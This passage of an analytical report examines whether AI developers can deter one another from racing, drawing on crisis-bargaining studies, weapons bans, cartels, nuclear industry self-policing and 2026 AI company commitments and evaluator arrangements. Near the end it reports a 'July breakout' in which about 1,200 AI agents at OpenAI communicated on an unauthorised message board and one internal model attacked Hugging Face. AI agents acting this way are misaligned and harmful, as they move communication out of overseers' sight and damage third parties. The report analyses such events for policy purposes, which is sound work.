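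Pfundstein Chamberlain also found that the United States carried out every threat it made to compel another state in a crisis between 1945 and 2007. More than half of the threats it made after the Cold War still failed. Saddam Hussein expected an attack in 2003 and resisted anyway, because he doubted that the Americans would do what was needed to remove him. A reputation for carrying out threats is thus different from a reputation for doing enough damage. Similarly, in the chain-store model, no reputation deters a challenger that would still profit after being punished.

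Earlier statistical work suggests that assurance matters too. Paul Huth and co-workers repeatedly found that states which had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse against the same opponent in the next, but they often found that bullying had a similar effect. If opponents had learned only about toughness, bullying should have helped. The result makes more sense if an opponent that expects rough treatment whatever it does has little reason to give way.

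Fighting to show resolve can also leave a state less willing to fight again. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, combined survey experiments, including one on members of the British Parliament, with statistics and historical cases. It found that backing down harms a state's reputation, but that fighting can too if other states see signs of war-weariness. A developer that has just paid for a long lawsuit against one rival may look less likely to sue another.

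### Leaders and countries

In theory, an unseen change of player can erode or renew a reputation. Between states, changes of leader are public, so the question is how much of a state's reputation leaves with its leader. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested this with two survey experiments in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018).

In the first, 1,804 Americans read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether its current leader had been in charge at the time, and whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. Participants then estimated how likely A was to stand firm now. On average, they put the chance at 80% if A had stood firm before and 35% if it had backed down. The size of this gap depended on the leader:

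| Leader's control over foreign policy | Gap if the leader has changed since | Gap if the leader is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | 35 percentage points | 51 percentage points |
| Complete | 28 percentage points | About 51 percentage points |

After a change of leader, a country kept about 69% of the effect of its past conduct if leaders had little control and about 55% if they had complete control. Having the same leader mattered less in the second experiment, a detailed scenario about a confrontation between the United States and Iran, where it added 5 points to the gap when the leader had little influence and 11 when the leader had a lot.

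The participants had nothing at stake, and the researchers told them how the country had behaved and who controlled its policy. Real observers have to work this out, so the effects may differ in size in real disputes. But the historical data also suggest that reputations survive a change of leader. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no significant difference between the effects of backing down under the current leader and under a previous one. Their test could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in the Iran experiment.

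For companies, this suggests that a reputation would outlast the chief executive, but less so where the chief executive decides alone. Rivals may also test a successor early. Renshon and colleagues cite research showing that new leaders face more such tests and act more resolutely in disputes. None of this evidence establishes how many years a reputation lasts. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed a ten-year decline in their measure, although they obtained similar results with other rates.

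### Poison gas in the Second World War

The statistics cover disputes that everyone could see, but in an AI race, a rival may be developing a dangerous system in secret. Two cases from the history of weapons show how much difference secrecy makes.

The major powers in Europe entered the Second World War with experience of large-scale gas warfare. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of gas, but many governments had joined on condition that they could reply in kind, and they kept stocks for that purpose. Armies rarely used gas on Europe's battlefields, though German forces did use it against Soviet defenders in quarries near Kerch in 1942. Germany and Japan were still willing to kill with gas elsewhere. Germany murdered millions of people with it in extermination camps, and Japan used it against Chinese troops, who could not reply in kind.

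The Allies tried to deter gas attacks with both a threat and an assurance. In May 1942 Winston Churchill warned that Britain would use gas against German cities if Germany used it on the Soviet army. In June 1943 Franklin Roosevelt promised retaliation in kind and also promised that the United States would not use gas first. A state could hardly have hidden a gas attack, since the victims would have known within minutes. The Allies were also ready to retaliate. They shipped mustard gas bombs to Italy in case they needed to reply, and dozens of people died when a German air raid hit the ship carrying the bombs at Bari in December 1943.

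It is hard to say how much reputation contributed. Germany had begun large-scale gas warfare on the Western Front in April 1915, and Britain had replied in kind that September, so there was little reason to doubt that the Allies would retaliate again. But Press's explanation also fits, because by 1943 Allied bombers could reach most German cities. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro gives more weight to the armies' own habits, because gas did not suit the way they had planned to fight and so they were poorly prepared to use it.

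Germany was also the only country with nerve agents, which are far deadlier than mustard gas. Its leaders did not know they were alone in having them, and their experts warned that the Allies probably had them too. Secrecy about capabilities thus encouraged restraint, because Germany overestimated how severe Allied retaliation would be.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. This cover was plausible because laboratories use much of the same equipment for vaccines as for weapons, and the treaty provided for no routine inspections.

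In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but outside experts disagreed for years about whether to believe the Soviet account. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect.

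With the payoffs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0) and a lag of 14 years, the grim trigger deters only a state that gives next year's payoff at least 95% of the weight of this year's. This calculation also assumes a full response once the other side learns of the violation, which the Soviet Union did not face. The United States had given up its biological weapons and did not rebuild them. American and British leaders instead raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, whose cooperation they wanted on many other issues. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

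Assurance had failed too. Soviet scientists who later described the programme said many of them had believed the United States was secretly running one as well. Without inspections, the Americans could not convincingly show that they had stopped.

The two bans also affected governments' ability to retaliate differently. States that promised not to use gas could still keep it ready, whereas states that obeyed the biological weapons ban had destroyed what they would have needed to retaliate quickly in kind. AI developers that agree to slow down would be closer to the first group, since they would still have the computers and staff to speed up again.

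### Why states refuse to be watched

Rivals could save a great deal by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the monitoring an agreement requires. Enough monitoring to show that each side is complying can also reveal where a state is weak.

An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that would expose cheating is no more than the most a state can allow without making an attack on it attractive. This condition is harder to meet when cheating is easy to hide, because more monitoring is needed, and when knowing where things are would help an attacker, because a state can safely allow less. Goodwill does not solve this problem, because even a state that intends to comply has to fear what its rival will do with the information.

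Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. Inspectors searching for forbidden weapons also learned about the organisations that hid materials and guarded Saddam Hussein. American and British aircraft bombed some of those organisations in December 1998. Iraq had a reason to obstruct inspectors even where it had no weapons left to hide, and its obstruction looked like evidence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in relations between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They calculate that the three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

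The problem arose again in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the biological weapons ban, partly because inspections might expose defence work and companies' trade secrets.

An AI developer has even more to lose from inspection, because much of what it wants to protect is information. Someone who can check how a company trained a model may also learn how to train a better one. Between states, an inspector who confirms the location of a data centre also tells a rival where to strike. An outside inspector who reports only whether a developer finished its agreed tests would reduce both risks, if the rival trusts the report.

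### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can deter one another without an agreement. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state comes close to superintelligence, its rivals face either domination by that state or a disaster if it loses control of the system. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they have a strong reason to disable the project first. Each state can foresee this and therefore does not attempt such a project.

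The proposal answers the argument that AGI leaves no chance of a second strike, because states would retaliate before the AI is finished. Responses range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort. To keep the peace, they want states to make clear which projects would provoke a response and to build data centres far from cities.

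To stop a project by sabotage, rivals must detect it in time, decide to act, and succeed. If each step has an 80% chance given the one before, sabotage stops about 51% of attempts. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a winning prize of 100, defection was worthwhile if it had more than an 18% chance of winning at once. Sabotage at this rate would double that threshold to 36%. But with a prize of 1,000, the threshold would rise only from 1.6% to 3.3%. To deter an attempt that would otherwise have an even chance of winning the larger prize, rivals would have to stop about 97% of attempts. These figures count only the lost chance of winning, so sabotage would deter more if it also harmed its target in other ways.

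Detection is likely to become harder. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms and chips do not depend on large data centres in known places, and that developers may in time be able to train advanced systems without such centres. Sabotage could then only delay progress. The largest clusters are still hard to hide, but developers can easily conceal the work they do on them.

Whether the threat is credible depends on what governments believe about AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop activity that looks harmless. Policymakers may think of superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. A state is also deterred only if it knows that its rivals take the danger seriously, so deterrence works only once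 the main governments believe in the danger. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

The threat may become more dangerous as defences improve. If developers learn to protect their systems against covert sabotage and cyberattack, missiles will be the only option left, and a government might fire them at the wrong data centre, believing it housed a rival's hidden project. *Against racing to AGI* accepts this but replies that an open race also makes war more likely, so the objection does not settle which course is safer. It adds that even a temporary halt would give researchers time to work on safety. It concludes that deterrence deserves further study, especially if a catastrophe or a decisive lead seemed close.

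Reputation could make the threat more believable, and attacks on nuclear programmes offer some precedent. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer showed in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq responded to the 1981 attack by putting far more people and money into a secret weapons programme, most of which outsiders discovered only after the Gulf War. A state that expected sabotage of its AI projects would have the same reason to hide them, and the proposal's supporters have to address this problem.

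## The record between companies in other industries

Competing companies have often made agreements that no court would enforce, so they had to watch and punish one another themselves. Most of the evidence comes from cartels, which are groups of competitors that agree to keep prices high or divide a market. Each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others, so the others need ways to detect cheating and respond to it. Other evidence comes from dominant companies that fought newcomers and from industries that tried to hold their members to a safety standard.

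### Price wars on the railways

In 1879 American railways set up the Joint Executive Committee to control freight rates from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The committee gave each railway a share of the traffic and collected weekly figures on what each one carried. A railway that lost traffic still could not tell whether a rival had secretly cut its rates or just had a good week. The firms in Green and Porter's model face the same uncertainty, and they fight price wars even when nobody has cheated.

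The economist Robert Porter tested the idea in 1983 with weekly data from 1880 to 1886. Changes in demand and costs alone could not explain the price movements, so the railways must have switched between cooperating and competing. The trade press reported cooperation in about 62% of the weeks. When the railways cooperated, they charged about two thirds more and carried about a third less grain, which raised their revenue by only about a tenth.

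It is less clear that the price wars held the cartel together. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the same cartel and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. But a price war that punishes cheating looks much like one that breaks out because the agreement has collapsed. Some of the railways' bad spells also coincided with unusually cheap shipping on the Great Lakes and canals. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed case studies of cartels in 19 industries and found this one the least stable. Its three periods of cooperation lasted an average of 1.7 years. Grain brokers even learned to profit from the price wars by storing their goods in Chicago until the next one.

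The railways' finances may have made them harder to deter. *The JEC Revisited* compares them with the express companies, which carried parcels and whose own cartel never broke down in the same years. The railways had large debts, while the express companies were all creditors. A company with debts to pay needs money soon, so it gives less weight to profits it would lose later. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) similarly found that members of modern cartels who were close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep to an agreement, although changes in general interest rates made no difference to otherwise stable cartels. An AI developer that will run out of money without a successful release may likewise care little about a punishment that comes a year later.

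### Talking first and punishing lightly

The Sugar Institute handled cheating very differently. Its fourteen members refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States, and it operated from the end of 1927 until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. A 2001 study by David Genesove and Wallace Mullin examined notes from its weekly meetings. Members agreed to sell on uniform, published terms, which made it hard to give one customer a secret discount, but the institute did not fix prices or output directly.

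When one refiner accused another of cheating, the accused could explain itself at a meeting, and sometimes it proved its innocence. Refiners did cheat, and they kept finding new ways to do it. According to Levenstein and Suslow, the others either ignored the violation or matched it, and outside the South they never responded by returning to full competition. Matching can be enough to deter cheating if the others notice within days, because the cheater then gains little.

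Other cartels made the cheat pay compensation. Members of a citric acid cartel in the early 1990s shared their sales figures every month. At the end of the year, a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had fallen short. In the bromine industry, a violation usually led to a negotiated payment. These penalties cost the cheat money and left the other members better off, whereas a price war hurts every member. AI developers could copy the idea by requiring a company that released a model too early to delay its next one.

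Mild penalties still depended on the ability to impose harsher ones. Before the First World War, the American company Dow agreed to leave certain bromide markets to German producers. When the war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow, and it immediately began selling in those markets.

Compensation also has a better record than retaliation in the larger samples. Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, which lasted 8.1 years on average. About a third had a scheme for compensating members whose sales fell short of the cartel's plan, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against cheating were significantly more likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities.

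A failing cartel has more cheating to punish, so this does not prove that retaliation destroyed the cartels. The result also fits the theory of reputation, in which a punisher with a strong reputation seldom has to fight. In either case, a developer that repeatedly has to retaliate against its rivals' breaches has probably not deterred them.

### Why agreements ended

Cheating was seldom the main reason a cartel ended, at least where researchers could separate it from other quarrels. Levenstein and Suslow brought together several samples:

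| Sample | Cheating or disagreement | New competitors or substitutes | War, legal action and other outside events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 43% | 26% | 30% |
| 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 (some with several causes) | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | 24% | 15% | 61% |
| 50 periods of cooperation in 19 industries | About a third | Just over a third | About a quarter |

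Only the last row separates cheating from disputes over the terms of the agreement. Cheating ended three of those 50 periods of cooperation, while disputes over terms ended about a quarter. Members argued over how to divide the market when demand changed or when one of them grew. The most successful cartels had ways to adjust to such changes without renegotiating the whole agreement.

Newcomers did more damage to cartels than cheating members did, because newcomers had never joined the agreement. Chinese companies' share of the world's vitamin B6 supply rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and in 1994 the cartel's members decided to abandon it. A safety standard among the leading AI developers would face the same problem. Even if its members never cheated, a company outside the agreement could catch up while they held back, and the members would have to decide whether to punish it, admit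 it or abandon the standard.

### Fighting newcomers to scare the rest

A company that fights one newcomer may also frighten others, as the chain store does in theory. The best evidence comes from American Tobacco, which dominated the US tobacco industry around 1900. The economist Malcolm Burns described how it won control of chewing tobacco, partly through a "plug war" in the mid-1890s. In 1986 he examined the prices it paid for 43 rivals between 1891 and 1906. It paid less for companies it had allegedly attacked with predatory pricing. It also paid less for companies that sold out peacefully, apparently because they had seen what happened to the others.

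The discount on peaceful sales almost directly measures the value of a reputation for fighting. But the owners of those companies could end the conflict permanently by selling, and they were paid for it. A developer that wants a rival to keep testing its models carefully needs the rival to keep complying for years.

The American Sugar Refining Company, which dominated sugar long before the Sugar Institute existed, also fought two price wars against newcomers. Each war ended when the company bought the new entrant and some smaller refiners, and the fighting lowered the price it paid for them. Yet most of the entrants made money overall, so later ones had little reason to stay away. The company also fought less hard in summer, when demand for sugar was high and low prices cost it more. A commitment type would have fought all year round, so an observant rival could tell that the company was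 weighing its losses.

British shipping cartels sometimes started price wars against new competitors and sometimes admitted them peacefully. *Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) examined 47 cases in which a new shipping line entered a route that a cartel controlled. A typical price war lasted three months and halved the price of shipping to the ports the newcomer served. Cartels were more likely to fight newcomers that were small, inexperienced or short of money, and to fight when trade was poor. *Social Status, Entry and Predation* (Podolny and Scott Morton, 1999) found that cartels were 40% less likely to attack a newcomer whose owner had high social status.

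This pattern suggests that the cartels fought companies they expected to outlast. A strong company that watched them ruin a weak one would have learned little about how they would treat it. Similarly, an AI developer that sues a start-up or cuts off its access to a model may deter other start-ups but not its main competitors.

Retaliation can also drive its victim to the authorities. A European cartel of insulated heating pipe makers tried for years to eliminate Powerpipe, a Swedish competitor. Powerpipe alleged that the cartel had lured away its managers and interfered with its contracts. It complained to the European Commission, and the resulting investigation ended the cartel.

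### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

In two industries, companies tried to police one another's safety after a disaster at one company damaged the whole industry's reputation. A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which committed members to codes of safe and clean practice. But the association relied mainly on members to report on themselves, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

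King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution records of members and non-members of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Members improved more slowly, and companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. The study could not establish how members would have behaved without the programme, but it found no sign that peer pressure alone made them cleaner. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that much of the harm from one company's failure falls on the whole industry, so each company has a reason to leave the effort to others. A poor performer can also join to benefit from the better members' reputation.

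The industry later changed the programme. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify compliance with a new security programme. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, reports that a federal study credited this research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. He concludes that effective programmes usually have outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

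After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other operators, visit each plant and give it a numerical grade. According to an account published by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the founders gave the institute ample authority to press individual members because the conduct of any one of them affected all. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from this shared danger. Based on well over 100 interviews, it describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a striking improvement after it.

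The institute first reports privately to the company's managers, and can then go to the chief executive and the board. Chief executives have also seen one another's grades at closed meetings. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists changes of leadership and the shutdown of a plant among the possible results of this pressure. Grades also affect what an operator pays for insurance, which James Ellis, a former head of the institute, considers one of the reasons the institute is effective.

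Some members challenged the institute in its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority. Even then, the institute sometimes needed the regulator to act before a company would change. The institute had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then told the company that its top management was at fault, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

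It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the institute. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators lost money in every unplanned shutdown. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports the institute's estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Research at MIT in 1998 found that the institute's work had led to fewer such shutdowns. Safer operation therefore also saved the companies money, which gave them a reason to accept criticism from their peers.

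Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the institute, but as of April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for suppliers. Several of the others were start-ups that had not decided whether its methods suited them. The head of the NRC has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to inspect plants less often. If the institute's influence depends partly on the regulator, successful self-policing could weaken that influence by leading the regulator to reduce its oversight.

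### What AI developers have and lack

There are few leading AI developers, and the record is mixed on whether small numbers help companies cooperate. Economists usually expect them to, because each member of a small group gains more from cooperation and can watch the others more easily. However, the railway committee failed with only three or four main members, while a Swedish beer cartel with between 23 and 193 members lasted 50 years. In an American sample that Levenstein and Suslow cite, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. Large cartels nearly always had a trade association to collect information and settle disputes, so good organisation can make up for large numbers.

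Cheating is harder to detect among AI developers than in a cartel. A customer who gets a discount may mention it to another supplier, but a company can use a new model internally for months without its rivals knowing. Cartels that had trouble detecting cheating sometimes hired an intermediary. European cardboard producers sent figures on their orders, sales and capacity to Fides, a Swiss firm that returned only the combined totals. Totals would not identify a developer that had skipped its tests, so an intermediary for AI developers would have to report on each company separately, as Amodei's embedded evaluators could.

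AI developers can retaliate individually, but they have no joint body that can grade each company, warn it privately and then take the matter to its board. Without one, each developer has to judge for itself whether a breach warrants a response. Developers would have to set up such a body in a way that antitrust law allows.

An outside authority can make peer pressure much stronger. In 2010, a presidential commission considered a version of the nuclear institute for the offshore drilling industry, and its co-chairman insisted that strong federal regulation would have to remain alongside it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). No equivalent of the NRC regulates American AI developers yet, though Amodei has called for a regulator.

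Such a regulator could also reward companies for reporting one another. American and European authorities reduce or waive the punishment of the first cartel member to confess, and companies use this selectively. Levenstein and Suslow describe how the French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble for fixing vitamin prices, told the authorities about a second cartel that had stopped being profitable but not about a third that still was. A developer might similarly report a shared breach of safety rules only after it stopped benefiting from the breach.

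The nuclear comparison is weakest on competition. Most American utilities had a local monopoly when they founded their institute, so they could criticise a neighbour's plant without standing to gain its customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a developer that accuses a rival of cutting corners may win business from that rival. This gives the public and other developers a reason to doubt the accusation even when it is true.

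## What AI developers have promised and done

OpenAI and Anthropic have put in writing how some of their own safety measures depend on what rivals do.

### Rules that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was careful, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. In April 2025 it added a rule to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for safeguards against severe harm, that says it may lower its own requirements if a rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival did and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

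Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models in February 2026. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company will now delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

| Rule | When it applies | What the developer does | What it tells a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Stops competing and helps | A careful leader has nothing to fear from OpenAI |
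| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A rival's high-risk system lacks comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but not as far | OpenAI may partly match a defection |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Is free to stop delaying | Anthropic may speed up if a rival catches up, however careful the rival is |

OpenAI's charter assures a careful leader of help but does not threaten a careless one, which would face only the competition it already faced. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help.

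OpenAI's 2025 rule is closer to a threat, but a weak one. A rival that cuts corners on safety keeps part of its advantage, because OpenAI has promised to stay safer than the rival. But if two companies both followed such a rule, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival created a serious risk without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

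Anthropic's 2026 promise to delay depends on its lead, so it lapses when a rival catches up, whether that rival is careful or reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader waits for its rival, and then both keep to the safe pace. Anthropic's promise lapses at the point where that joint restraint would begin. Anthropic could still choose to hold back, but the promise gives rivals no reason to expect it. A rival that wants Anthropic to keep delaying also has a reason to hide how close it is to catching up.

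Rivals must also judge whether a company will keep its rules. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the third level of its safety protections. In 2023, the company had promised to define the fourth level before its models reached the third. By the release, it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests included in the original promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision. The company's main list of changes left out the removal of the promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page showed it. A rival that missed the change would have kept relying on a promise that Anthropic had dropped.

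A developer can be penalized for a refusal that its rivals don't join, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic did gain some public support, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Axios quotes Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, who blames the companies for the race because they never pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

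### How the companies came to endorse a slowdown

At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he replied, adding that coordination would be hard. On a panel with Hassabis at the same meeting, Amodei said he would also prefer more time, but that competition with China stood in the way. If the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he said, the race would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident the two could work it out.

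Such statements reassure rivals only if the speaker can commit the company. Shapira's *Special Report* includes a transcript of Hassabis's answer. It also reports that a senior policy employee at Google DeepMind later replied to a post in favour of a coordinated slowdown with a meme in which a character points a rifle at someone wearing a Pause AI hat. Shapira complained that this left people guessing whether Hassabis spoke for the company.

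The July breakout at OpenAI made the danger of uncontrolled AI more concrete. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, it involved about 1,200 AI agents, hundreds of which exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and slowed other development. In a ChinaTalk discussion, the writer Jasmine Sun said that many journalists had dismissed warnings about uncontrolled AI as speculation until they saw another serious company get hacked.

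In their letter at the end of July, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the employees asked for government help but did not ask their own employers to go first.

Amodei went further on September 12, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Berkowitz, the essay appeared at 10 a.m., and within an hour Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the developer formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

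The companies had agreed on slowing down, but not on what that meant. Amodei wanted capabilities to advance more slowly. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would protect the public from some untested products, but it would also lengthen the detection lag.

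Public support for a slowdown had some cost, as AI stocks fell that week, but it did not commit anyone to act. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes companies that would not slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that they only wanted rules that would protect them from competitors.

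Neither of the governments that could enforce a slowdown welcomed the essay. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

### What the companies did next

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, bring in an outside evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could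 both pass their audits while meeting different standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to raise suspicions about each other before acting on them, much as American sugar refiners did in the 1930s.

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced the six-week delay to its next training run. He also said that for 14 days after training a model, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and similar work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued during the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

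These measures may slow AI less than they appear to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delayed training run pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He estimates that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are all middle estimates from wide ranges. If they are roughly right, a rival should see the waiting period as a greater sacrifice than the delayed training run, but it is also harder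 to check from outside.

OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass humans, which companies could raise as they proved they could handle the risks. They also wanted common safety guidelines, because otherwise a cautious company would lose to a reckless one. UA.News notes that they did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the guidelines. Amodei's answer to that problem is the regulator he has called for.

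OpenAI also offered perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a way to track progress, and promised to publish its own results regularly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Even if they all calculated it the same way, it would measure only their capability and not how they behave.

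### What outsiders can see

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but its co-founder Dario Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as a remedy. He believes they would also make it easier for companies to set voluntary standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

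By October 15, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had offices and computers at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. The evaluators can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

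Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own evaluators.

Commercial secrecy limits what rivals can learn in this way. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, and it treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets. METR researchers on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Rivals might therefore learn from a report that Anthropic had skipped a safety test, but not that it had doubled the computing power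 behind its next model. So the evaluators could do more to enforce a standard of careful testing than a limit on the speed of development.

OpenAI promised in September to follow Anthropic's example and had announced its own evaluators by November 19. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called them "somewhat embedded". He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving outsiders the full access an employee has, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that companies control the audits until they settle and publish their commitments.

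Outsiders know even less about models that a company has not released. Holland & Knight report that about 95% of the agents in the July breakout were running an internal OpenAI research model. The public learned what that model could do partly because it had attacked another company, Hugging Face, which is now in talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### Has a developer made a rival pay?

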